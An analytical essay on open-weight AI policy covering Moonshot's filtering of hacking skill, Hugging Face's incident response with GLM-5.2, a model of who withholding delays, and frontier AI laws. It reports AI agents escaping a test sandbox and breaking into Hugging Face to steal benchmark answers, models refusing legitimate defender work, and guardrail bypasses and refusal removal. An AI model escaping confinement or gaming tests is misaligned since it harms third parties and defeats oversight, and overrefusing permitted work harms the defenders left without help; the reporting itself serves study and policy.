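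Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Closed American models set that frontier, and their developers restrict their use with filters, monitoring and vetting. Moonshot could therefore keep its word while publishing an open-weight model that matched Astra, even though the release would give Astra's abilities to anyone with enough computers.

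A stricter promise would set its limit at the best model people can already download. Moonshot's internal test gives some idea of that limit. A recent DeepSeek model scored 85.7% and GLM-5.3 scored 57.1%, according to IT之家. The untreated version of K3.1 Pro would have beaten both, while the released version scored lower than the DeepSeek model. By this one measure, removing the data kept Moonshot from raising the highest score among the Chinese models it tested.

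### Whether the limit will hold

The Indian Express noted that nobody had independently verified Moonshot's results. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the announcement was a launch post, not a technical report, and that outsiders couldn't check the figures until Moonshot released the weights.

Now that the weights are public, other researchers can measure K3.1 Pro's skill themselves, at least on tests that Moonshot doesn't keep private. They will find it harder to check the fall from 90.5%, because Moonshot appears not to have released the version that scored higher. Without that version, they couldn't confirm that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have been more skilled.

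Removing data has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because getting past a refusal is less useful if the model never learned the relevant skill. Outside testers got past the refusals of two other Kimi models, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. Moonshot replied that it was reviewing the findings and welcomed independent testing. Filtered models also tend to resist hostile fine-tuning better, according to research that Bengio and colleagues cite.

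Moonshot's filtering may be less effective. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the new model presumably retains any hacking knowledge K3 had. The company also kept the model's general programming ability, and much of hacking is understanding code well enough to see how it could fail. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reported that Moonshot acknowledged the model could still identify security flaws, though the company said other advanced models were better at it.

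A user with suitable training material might be able to restore the missing skill. Moonshot's two scores are for the model without this extra training, so they don't show how much effort it would take. The model's size offers some protection, because further training of 2.8 trillion parameters needs far more computing power than most criminals have. But one capable group could do the training and publish the result, as people have done with gpt-oss.

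### Why Moonshot held back

The week before Moonshot's announcement, the Chinese government proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find flaws. If officials applied such rules to published weights, which people abroad can download, Moonshot might have trouble releasing a model that was too good at hacking.

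The draft probably didn't cause the filtering, because Moonshot must have removed the data before or during training, well before it had a finished model to announce. It might still have heard about the rules in advance, since Chinese companies often deal closely with officials. The draft could more easily have influenced how prominently Moonshot advertised the filtering.

Moonshot also had reason to protect its reputation. Mint, again citing Bloomberg, reports that the company had raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and might sell shares in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027. Since July, two governments had published evidence that K3 would assist with attacks, and an American official had accused the company of copying. Investors could reasonably worry that a crime committed with a Kimi model would lead to bans or lawsuits.

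In terms of the race game, K3's success had turned Moonshot from an obscure rival into a widely watched one. Such a company has more reason to be careful, even if it has signed nothing. This supports the hope that reputation can restrain open-weight developers, but Moonshot came under that pressure only after K3's weights were public.

Some people at Moonshot may have thought it wrong to publish a better hacking tool. The company measured what its filtering achieved and admitted that the model remained capable. A firm interested only in publicity could have announced that it had removed dangerous data and left out the awkward score of 81%.

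Restraint doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot much, however. Most customers want help with programming, documents or financial research, and Moonshot reported results close to the best on these tasks. In its own tests, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer work, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. A firm under competitive pressure can easily take a precaution that its customers don't notice. Moonshot would give stronger evidence of restraint if it filtered a later model in a way that made it worse at ordinary programming, particularly after the company had sold its shares.

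### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI had faced a similar decision in 2025, when it was preparing to publish the weights of gpt-oss. Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July. The next day, OpenAI postponed gpt-oss indefinitely to run more safety tests.

If OpenAI had mainly feared losing users, a strong new competitor should have made it hurry. A less flattering possible explanation is that OpenAI wanted time to improve a model that suddenly looked ordinary. The dates don't establish OpenAI's motive, but they are poor evidence that K2 led it to skip precautions.

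OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss to test how dangerous a determined user could make the model. Moonshot compared two versions of K3.1 Pro to measure how much the filtering had reduced the model's skill at release. OpenAI's question matters more for an open-weight model, because users can keep changing the weights indefinitely.

Moonshot could have done both by filtering the data and then paying a team to try to restore what the filtering had removed. Now that the weights are public, AISI or any other group with enough computing power could run that test on K3.1 Pro without Moonshot's permission and find out how much work it takes to recover the missing 9.5 points.

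## Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open model, and whom withholding delays

In July 2026 Hugging Face used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in on its servers, because filters meant to stop attackers had caused the American closed models it tried first to refuse much of the work. People usually justify withholding a dangerous ability on the grounds that it slows attackers, but this argument is weaker if withholding slows defenders even more. Commey (2026) built an economic model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* to work out when that happens.

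### The attack and the refusals

The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI had been testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped from the test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions, and broke in to steal them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 16 July but realised only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

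Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with the help of AI, but it still had to find out what the intruder had done. The log contained more than 17,000 actions, and Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the attacking agents had encrypted much of the code they used. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days.

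Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis through the paid services of leading American developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers blocked these requests because their filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

Early reports, such as Fortune's (2026), didn't name the provider. On 27 July, Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). It named Anthropic's Opus and Fable models (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*) and said they had "refused a large part of that work", so they presumably did some of it. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the filters treated taking an exploit apart the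 same as launching one.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords and the attacker's data inside the company. Hugging Face describes using the model to work out what had happened, though some headlines credited the Chinese model with stopping the attack. The company advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

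OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals and switched off its usual filters for the test. When Hugging Face made that statement, it assumed instead that the attacker had either tricked a closed model or used an open one without restrictions. Because the attack never had to get past OpenAI's usual filters, the episode is poor evidence about whether filters stop criminals, but much better evidence that they can block a legitimate user at a bad moment.

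### Refusals as a reason to switch

At least for one job, Hugging Face left a company with voluntary safety commitments because of that company's precautions. This is a clearer example of losing a customer that way than any sales figures. Hugging Face also valued keeping the data in-house, but that can't have been the deciding reason, since it had tried the American services first.

Z.ai earned nothing directly from the switch, because Hugging Face ran the downloaded weights itself, but it did get valuable publicity. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reported fears that American filters could drive customers to Chinese competitors, and noted that GLM-5.2 had climbed the usage charts on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. But GLM-5.2 was also cheaper than its American rivals and had been gaining users since its launch in June, so the charts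 can't measure the effect of refusals.

Other security specialists had similar complaints. In June, before the attack, Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reported criticism of Fable 5 for passing cyber questions to less capable models. In *The safety penalty*, written for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argued that increasingly restrictive models were hampering teams that respond to attacks.

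LeMagIT's *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité* quotes a malware analyst who tried Kimi K3 and wondered why his team was paying Anthropic. It also describes a test in which Anna Pham of the security company Huntress gave K3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same task. Claude was faster, but K3 found a technical clue that Claude missed. So even in security work, a customer might prefer a Chinese model for reasons other than its willingness to help.

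David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, went further than Hugging Face. He claimed that K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. Like Alder's excuse for dropping its filter, his argument leaves out what filters on American and Chinese models together might prevent. CNA also points out that attackers have tricked models by pretending to be defenders, so a filter that let through everyone who claimed to be investigating a crime would be easy to defeat.

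Hugging Face isn't a typical victim. It had the computers and staff to run a large model at short notice, while a small hospital might have had to wait or do without. Its business also depends on open models, and its co-founder Clément Delangue used the episode to argue that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions. Commey notes that nobody gave the same logs to several models under the same conditions. We can't determine from one case how often closed models refuse defenders, how long exemptions take, or how much GLM-5.2 contributed to the investigation.

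### OpenAI's exemption

OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for approved security users. In its account of the attack, OpenAI (2026) encouraged other defenders to apply. It didn't announce weaker filters for everyone else.

The exemption could be a response to competition from GLM-5.2, but OpenAI had also just broken into Hugging Face's servers and had an obvious duty to help. The exemption also didn't solve the original problem, because the models that had refused the work were Anthropic's. Anthropic did not immediately respond when reporters asked whether its safeguards were hindering security work, according to CNA.

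Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told CNA that the filters were creating an opening for competitors but that companies shouldn't simply remove them. He wanted developers to decide which customers could use which abilities. Such exemptions let a company keep its filters for the general public while winning back some of the customers most likely to leave because of them.

An exemption helps most if the customer has it before an attack begins. Commey suggests an emergency procedure in which a developer would give an identified victim access to its model for one investigation. The victim would use the model in an isolated workspace, with secure logs reviewed afterwards, but would still have to send sensitive data to another company. Alternatively, a developer could let critical organisations run a vetted model on their own machines without publishing the model.

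### Who finds a substitute first

Commey's model begins with a developer that has a dangerous but useful AI model and must decide whether to withhold it. Three groups would use it:

- Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, who can look for a substitute if the developer refuses them.
- Opportunistic attackers, who would misuse a model that was easy to get but wouldn't go to much trouble to find one.
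- Defenders, such as companies and volunteers who maintain software.

A substitute is any other model good enough for the task. A sophisticated attacker might steal the withheld model's weights, distill the model, buy access to it through an intermediary or use a foreign competitor's model. Many defenders can't or won't do some of these things.

Commey gives each group a rate at which its members find substitutes. If the rate is λ per year, the chance that a member still lacks a substitute after t years is e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years. In the paper's main example, the rate is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so these attackers wait an average of 1.05 years and defenders wait 1.43.

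| Time since the developer withheld the model | Attackers without a substitute | Defenders without a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 62% | 70% |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% |
| 3 years | 6% | 12% |

Releasing the model at the start would have helped the people who still lack a substitute. After one year, that is about 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders, so if the model is equally useful to both groups, a release would have helped defenders more.

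Commey also adds up access over time, giving less weight to later access. At the paper's discount rate of 0.35, permanent access from the first day is worth 1/0.35, or about 2.86 years of access now. Withholding the model reduces that by 1/(λ + 0.35). Attackers lose 0.77 years and defenders lose 0.95, a difference of 0.18 years in the attackers' favor.

The group that finds substitutes faster loses less access time, whatever the discount rate. Withholding therefore gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access time if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. If the two groups' rates were swapped, defenders would be ahead by the same 0.18 years.

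### Why the model doesn't recommend release

Access time does not measure harm done or prevented. If the withheld model is more useful for attack than for defence, releasing it can strengthen attackers more than defenders, even though fewer attackers lack a substitute. With rates of 0.95 and 0.70, a release after one year does this if the model is more than 28% more useful to attackers. In Commey's main example it is 16% more useful to them, so a release adds 0.43 units of ability to the average attacker and 0.47 to the average defender, a much narrower difference than before.

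Opportunistic attackers could matter more because they have almost no substitute while the developer withholds the model. Releasing it gives them nearly all of the model's ability, compared with 39% for sophisticated attackers and 50% for defenders.

Suppose that giving the model to all defenders would prevent 10 units of harm, and giving it to all sophisticated attackers would cause 10. After a year, a release would prevent about 5.0 units that withholding would not have prevented, and cause 3.9 through sophisticated attackers. The release would do slightly more good than harm if opportunistic attackers caused 1 unit, but more harm than good if they caused 2, even though sophisticated attackers still find substitutes faster than defenders.

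The developer could release the weights with trained refusals. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers remove the refusals, but that the refusals deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and defenders lose 13% of the benefit. In the second example, this would reduce the net harm from 0.9 units to 0.3. Refusals that experts can easily remove may therefore still be worth including, even though this release would still do more harm than good.

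Commey also adds benefits such as privacy and lower prices, and subtracts a penalty because nobody can recall published weights. The full model scores four policies, and higher scores are better. All four scores are negative because the estimated harm exceeds the other benefits.

| Policy | Score in the main example | Share of 2,048 other examples in which it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Access for chosen defenders, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
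| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

In the main example, the best policy is to give chosen defenders the AI model 1.72 years before everyone else. So even when attackers find substitutes faster, immediate release isn't necessarily best. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as advice, because it is close to the two-year maximum the analysis allows.

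The last column depends on which examples Commey chose to include, so it doesn't give the probability that each policy is right. Controlled access does best in only 7.7% of cases when the assumptions vary over a narrow range, but in 32.3% when they vary over a wide one.

### How much a head start is worth

Anthropic's restricted offer of Mythos 5 and Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 were both versions of the defenders-first policy. In Commey's model, chosen defenders gain a real head start only if they are protected before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Fixing software takes time, and an AI model that can find a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the repair.

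The main example assumes that a chosen defender takes nearly five months on average to put protection in place. A two-week delay like Z.ai's then gives the defender about a 9% chance of finishing in time, and a six-month delay gives about 60%. An unlimited delay gives only 72%, because some attackers will find a substitute first.

Faster repairs would help more than a very long delay. If defenders took an average of two years to make repairs and sophisticated attackers found a substitute in three months, defenders would finish first only 11% of the time with a one-year delay, and a permanent delay would barely improve those odds.

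### What is measured and what is assumed

The figures of 0.95 and 0.70 are assumptions that Commey chose to show how the model works. The discount rate, the usefulness of the AI model and the effects of safeguards are also assumptions.

AISI measured the lag of four to seven months by comparing release dates. A criminal group might steal a model sooner, or need months after an open release to assemble the computers and people to use it. Homeland Security News Wire mentions reports that unauthorised parties had gained access to restricted models. Such access would make withholding less effective, but a few reports aren't enough to estimate how long criminal groups wait on average.

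Commey lists six quantities that researchers would need to measure. Two are how long sophisticated attackers and different kinds of defenders take to find a substitute. The third is how long defenders then need to turn access into working protection. The fourth is how much harm would come from people who could get a model only through an easy public release. The fifth is how much protection additional defenders would provide, and what it costs compared with an attack. The last is how often filters block legitimate security work and how long it takes to get an exemption. Hugging Face's experience is one example of such a block, but it doesn't show how often they happen.

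The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. Hugging Face found one quickly because Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 the month before, and any attacker could have downloaded it on the same day. If everyone depended on the same open release, withholding an American model would delay both sides equally. Sophisticated attackers would gain an advantage only through routes defenders don't use, such as theft, or by putting the new model to work faster.

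An open release also weakens the assumption that opportunistic attackers have no substitute for a withheld model. Once GLM-5.2 was public, withholding a model of similar ability would delay them very little, although withholding a much better one could still slow them down.

Hardware costs also affect who can use an open model. Commey notes that Moonshot recommended at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3. An organised criminal group might rent these more easily than a small charity that maintains important software, so even an open release could favour the attacker.

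Developers have commercial reasons to withhold or publish their models. Commey points out that withholding a model protects a closed developer's subscription income even if it does nothing for security. An open developer may gain users and weaken its competitors by publishing its weights, while other people suffer the misuse. Either company could sincerely believe that its policy protects the public. Commey wants developers to record how often they refuse legitimate security work and how quickly defenders turn access into protection. These records would let outsiders check whether a delay had given anyone time to prepare.

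## Whether the law should cover developers that do not sign

A law can bind developers that have never signed a pledge. If officials could enforce it, the law would remove much of the advantage those developers have over careful rivals. In July 2026, reports suggested that some US officials wanted to go further and ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The technology industry objected, and by November the debate had moved to which developers a federal safety law should cover and whether states could still pass stricter laws.

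### The open letter of July 2026

On 24 July, eight days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, 25 companies and groups published an open letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed, and that these leaders in closed models would gain most from a crackdown on open ones.

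OpenAI and Google soon signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signers by 2 August and described OpenAI as a later signer. The letter's list had passed 270 names by 3 August and includes Google. Anthropic, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on it.

The signers argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task. Open models also make cloud companies and chip makers compete, and let customers avoid depending on a single supplier.

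The signers say defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They argue that outsiders can examine an open model and fix its flaws, while a closed model may fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect. They also argue that if everyone relied on a few closed models, one breach could do enormous damage. The signers concede that a developer loses control of its weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they don't think a ban is the right response. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

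Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 that same month supports the signers' point about defenders. Stable Diffusion 1.5 fits their case less well. Researchers could find abuse images in its training data because the index was public, and the signers praise this kind of outside scrutiny. But nobody could then withdraw the model from the people who were misusing it.

That history also makes it hard to accept the signers' request for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", because an open developer that waited for such harms would already have released the weights.

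### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He said that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but do little for safety, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

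His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the worst model might be one it kept secret. He also worries about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological attacks, and he thinks open weights could add to those risks because developers can't monitor or withdraw them.

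Amodei supports three measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- It should crack down on distillation on an industrial scale, which he says lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass through safety testing before release.

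The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. Amodei accepts that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. The signers call for rigorous testing and accept that some copying of closed models is unlawful, but they defend distillation as a normal technique. They don't call for compulsory testing or say what should happen to an open model that fails.

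The main factual dispute is whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, particularly in biology. An attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when it goes well. He wants tests to settle the question, but tests of an AI model can only measure what it helps people do, not how quickly hospitals or software companies will respond, which Commey's model suggests matters just as much.

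### Whether the rules would protect large companies

David Sacks and other critics called the closed developers' position regulatory capture, meaning that rules supposedly written to benefit the public would entrench the companies they applied to. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) also said that closed developers stood to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* reported that Sacks had also accused Anthropic of lobbying to hold back Chinese competitors.

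Covering developers that do not sign could burden small companies more than large ones, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If an annual safety audit cost $5 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $15 million would spend a third. An open-weight start-up might be in a worse position still, since it gives away the product that a closed developer would sell.

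Amodei answers that testing should exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. This protects most small firms, but not one whose model turns out to be highly capable, and critics could fairly say that large companies fear such a competitor most. But a model with a virus expert's knowledge is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. The government could pay for the tests, which would spare the start-up the expense without exempting its model.

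Both sides have money at stake, so their motives are a poor guide to who is right. Anthropic would gain if rules slowed its open competitors. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent computers to them. Amodei rejected a ban on Chinese models in American businesses, the measure that would have protected his company most directly. But he supports chip controls and action on distillation, which would also hurt Anthropic's rivals.

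### The White House exemption

In June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme in which the government tests advanced models before release. On 4 August officials described the testing framework to AI companies at a private meeting. Several news organisations then reported that open-weight models would be exempt, but they disagreed about which developers' models the exemption would cover.

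Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that the White House framework exempted open models from American companies (*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Only American developers of closed models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would submit their models for review. The exemption also covered Chinese open-weight models, according to *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) covered the exemption in Politico the next morning (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*).

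Reports of the exemption for Chinese models are based on anonymous accounts. Bloomberg cited people familiar with a private discussion, and the White House had no immediate comment. Xinhua, China's state news agency, relied on the American press in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) and said the White House didn't intend to publish the framework. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, spoke publicly that week in favour of American open-source AI and a "flexible" framework, but he didn't confirm an exemption for Chinese models.

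The accounts may still be compatible. If the programme covers only closed American models, as Ramkumar's sources said, it leaves out Chinese models without a special exemption. Leaving them out would also have little practical effect, because a voluntary programme couldn't have made Moonshot submit anything. American testers can download its models once they are public, as they did with GLM-5.2.

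The exemption matters more for American companies. According to Xinhua, the executive order allows the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. Ramkumar reported that OpenAI had delayed its latest models while officials finished the framework, and that executives thought it risky to skip the review even though it was voluntary. A closed developer would therefore face a delay that an American open-weight developer with an equally dangerous model would avoid. Xinhua added that officials might later review exempt models that made a leap in capability, which would reduce this advantage if the review took place before the weights were released.

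### Whom the laws cover

Most laws on advanced AI cover models based on how much computation was used to train them, measured in operations, or individual calculations. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to JD Supra, a developer faces extra duties if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same two thresholds. Illinois passed a related law, SB 315, in 2026.

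The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Act exempts open models from some of its paperwork only if they fall below the threshold. It also covers foreign developers that offer their models in Europe.

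Europe also has a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they are complying with the law. When the code opened for signature in 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused, and none of the leading Chinese developers signed. Companies that reject the code must still obey the law, whereas those that didn't sign the White House pledges weren't bound by them.

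The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would create three levels of duty for developers whose models pass 10²⁶ operations. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out:

- All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
- Large ones would also need a safety framework and a yearly independent audit. These are developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
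- Very large ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their precautions were good enough.

The audit for large developers is less of a burden on small firms than critics suggest when they call it regulatory capture. A company that has spent $1 billion over three years has averaged $333 million a year, so a $5 million audit would add about 1.5% to its annual spending.

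Two developers illustrate how much the thresholds matter. Cedar is an invented American start-up that publishes its weights. It trained its best model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, earns $15 million a year and has spent $200 million over three years. Moonshot, a real developer, passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue in August 2026.

Moonshot's computing power has to be estimated. UDN's *彭博：美擬豁免開放權重AI模型安全測試 陸企大模型也適用*, a Taiwanese report, cites Bloomberg as saying that an agreement with Alibaba gave Moonshot the use of about 20,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for a recent Nvidia processor, all of them together would reach Europe's threshold in about two weeks and the American one in about five months. Moonshot also needs chips to serve its customers, but these 20,000 were only part of its supply.

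| Rule | Cedar | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Covered | Almost certainly covered |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, heavier duties | Not covered | Possibly covered from 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | Not covered | Possibly covered |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Not covered | Possibly covered |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Not covered | Not covered |

California bases its heavier duties on the previous year's revenue, which delays them for fast-growing companies. If Moonshot's revenue held at a rate of at least $1 billion a year, it would earn at least $417 million in the last five months of 2026. It would then probably pass $500 million for the year and face the heavier duties in 2027, if its models were above the computing threshold. Unless it had already earned $500 million in 2025, it could publish both K3 and K3.1 Pro before those duties began.

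The FRONTIER Act's top level would not cover Moonshot, because the company's revenue over three years is well below $5 billion. Moonshot would avoid the strictest outside assessment, although its models are far closer to the frontier than Cedar's. Alibaba's revenue of more than $100 billion a year would meet every revenue threshold, so its coverage would depend on its computing and AI spending.

### Ways around the thresholds

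Revenue is a particularly poor measure of an open-weight developer's reach. Suppose investors give Cedar $1.5 billion and it trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, but it earns only $45 million over three years because most people download the weights for free. Cedar would avoid the FRONTIER Act's framework and audit requirements, even if millions of people used its model. Replacing "both" with "either" in the bill's test of revenue and spending would cover Cedar. Dropping the revenue test would also cover it, and the $1 billion spending test would still exempt small firms.

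Cedar would still have to publish a report on the model. The report would list any risk assessments made under a safety framework, but Cedar wouldn't need a framework, so it could apparently comply by reporting that it had made none.

Developers can also stay below a threshold through distillation. California's definition, as CounselStack reproduces it, counts the original training run and any later training the developer applies, but it doesn't mention computation used to train a different model whose answers the developer copied. The New York State Senate's 2025 text of the RAISE Act, as first introduced, explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model. That approach would cover some followers, but officials would first have to prove that distillation had occurred, which outsiders have struggled to do for K3 and GLM-5.2.

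A person who removes the refusals from a downloaded model also falls outside California's definition of a frontier developer, which covers only those who did the large-scale computing themselves. This exemption is sensible for a student experimenting at home, but it leaves nobody with a duty to assess the modified version. That version may go unassessed unless the original developer assessed the effects of such a change before release.

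Thresholds can become outdated too. JD Supra cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by early 2030. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, said it focused on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). At its lowest threshold, the act may soon cover many more. Yet as training becomes more efficient, developers may be able to build equally dangerous models with less computation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let officials raise the threshold to exempt harmless models but not lower it to cover dangerous ones, which would require a new law.

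### What the FRONTIER Act would do about open weights

The bill covers both open and closed models. Publishing the weights of an existing model can count as a "substantial modification", in which case the developer has to release a new report. The new report matters because tests of a closed model with its filters on reveal little about what people could do with the weights. However, developers wouldn't need anyone's permission to publish the weights, and could release the report at the same time.

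If a model posed an imminent danger of catastrophe, the Secretary of Commerce could order its developer to stop developing, deploying or using it. Breaking the order could cost the developer up to $10 million a day. The order could shut down a closed model within hours, but it wouldn't affect existing copies of an open-weight one.

The bill may also limit the marginal-risk ratchet, in which each developer treats the danger from its rivals' releases as the baseline. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the only other sources are AI models of the same general kind. A developer therefore couldn't claim this exception by showing that GLM-5.2 gives similar answers.

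Another part of the definition is less clear. It covers help with making a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that any help a free model can give is publicly available. Lawmakers could settle this by stating in the bill that help from another AI model doesn't count as publicly available.

Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the bill the most promising federal proposal so far. He likes that it would license organisations to judge each very large developer's precautions instead of writing technical standards into law, because such standards would quickly go out of date. But the bill could still allow undercutting, because these judgements would apply to the companies already under the closest scrutiny, while a developer like Moonshot would face at most an audit of whether it followed its own framework.

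Enforcement against a foreign developer would be harder still. The bill covers companies that operate in "interstate or foreign commerce", which would include one selling its service to Americans. It allows fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. But a company with no American offices or bank accounts could refuse to pay. It could also stop selling to Americans, who could still download its weights from someone else. A fine is a stronger threat to a company like Moonshot if it plans to raise money from international investors.

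### Where the bills stand

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first put their safety rules in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released in June. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, warned that the draft could override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that the House Science Committee had approved eleven bills from the package but none had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

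The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that she hadn't released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte hadn't accepted the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

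Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so her version has better prospects after January. If the old bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends, its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Meanwhile, California's law is in force, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

If stronger state laws survive, California or New York could close gaps in the federal thresholds, but companies might have to follow several sets of rules. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a reasonable concern for firms that build ordinary AI products, but a law limited to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would spare most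 of them.

### Testing for capability instead of size

A law could instead cover any model that can do certain dangerous things, whatever it cost to train. Amodei prefers this approach. It would cover distilled or unusually efficient models that fall below a computing threshold, and exempt a huge model that is good at translation but useless for attacks.

Somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law requires tests, but a quick first check needn't cost much. AISI calculated a price of about $6 for each short hacking task with GLM-5.2. At that price, running 70 such tasks once would cost roughly $430, though harder tasks would cost more. A developer could then pay for longer tests only if its model did well. Biology is more difficult, since Anthropic could no longer determine from its own quick tests whether the risk was high or low.

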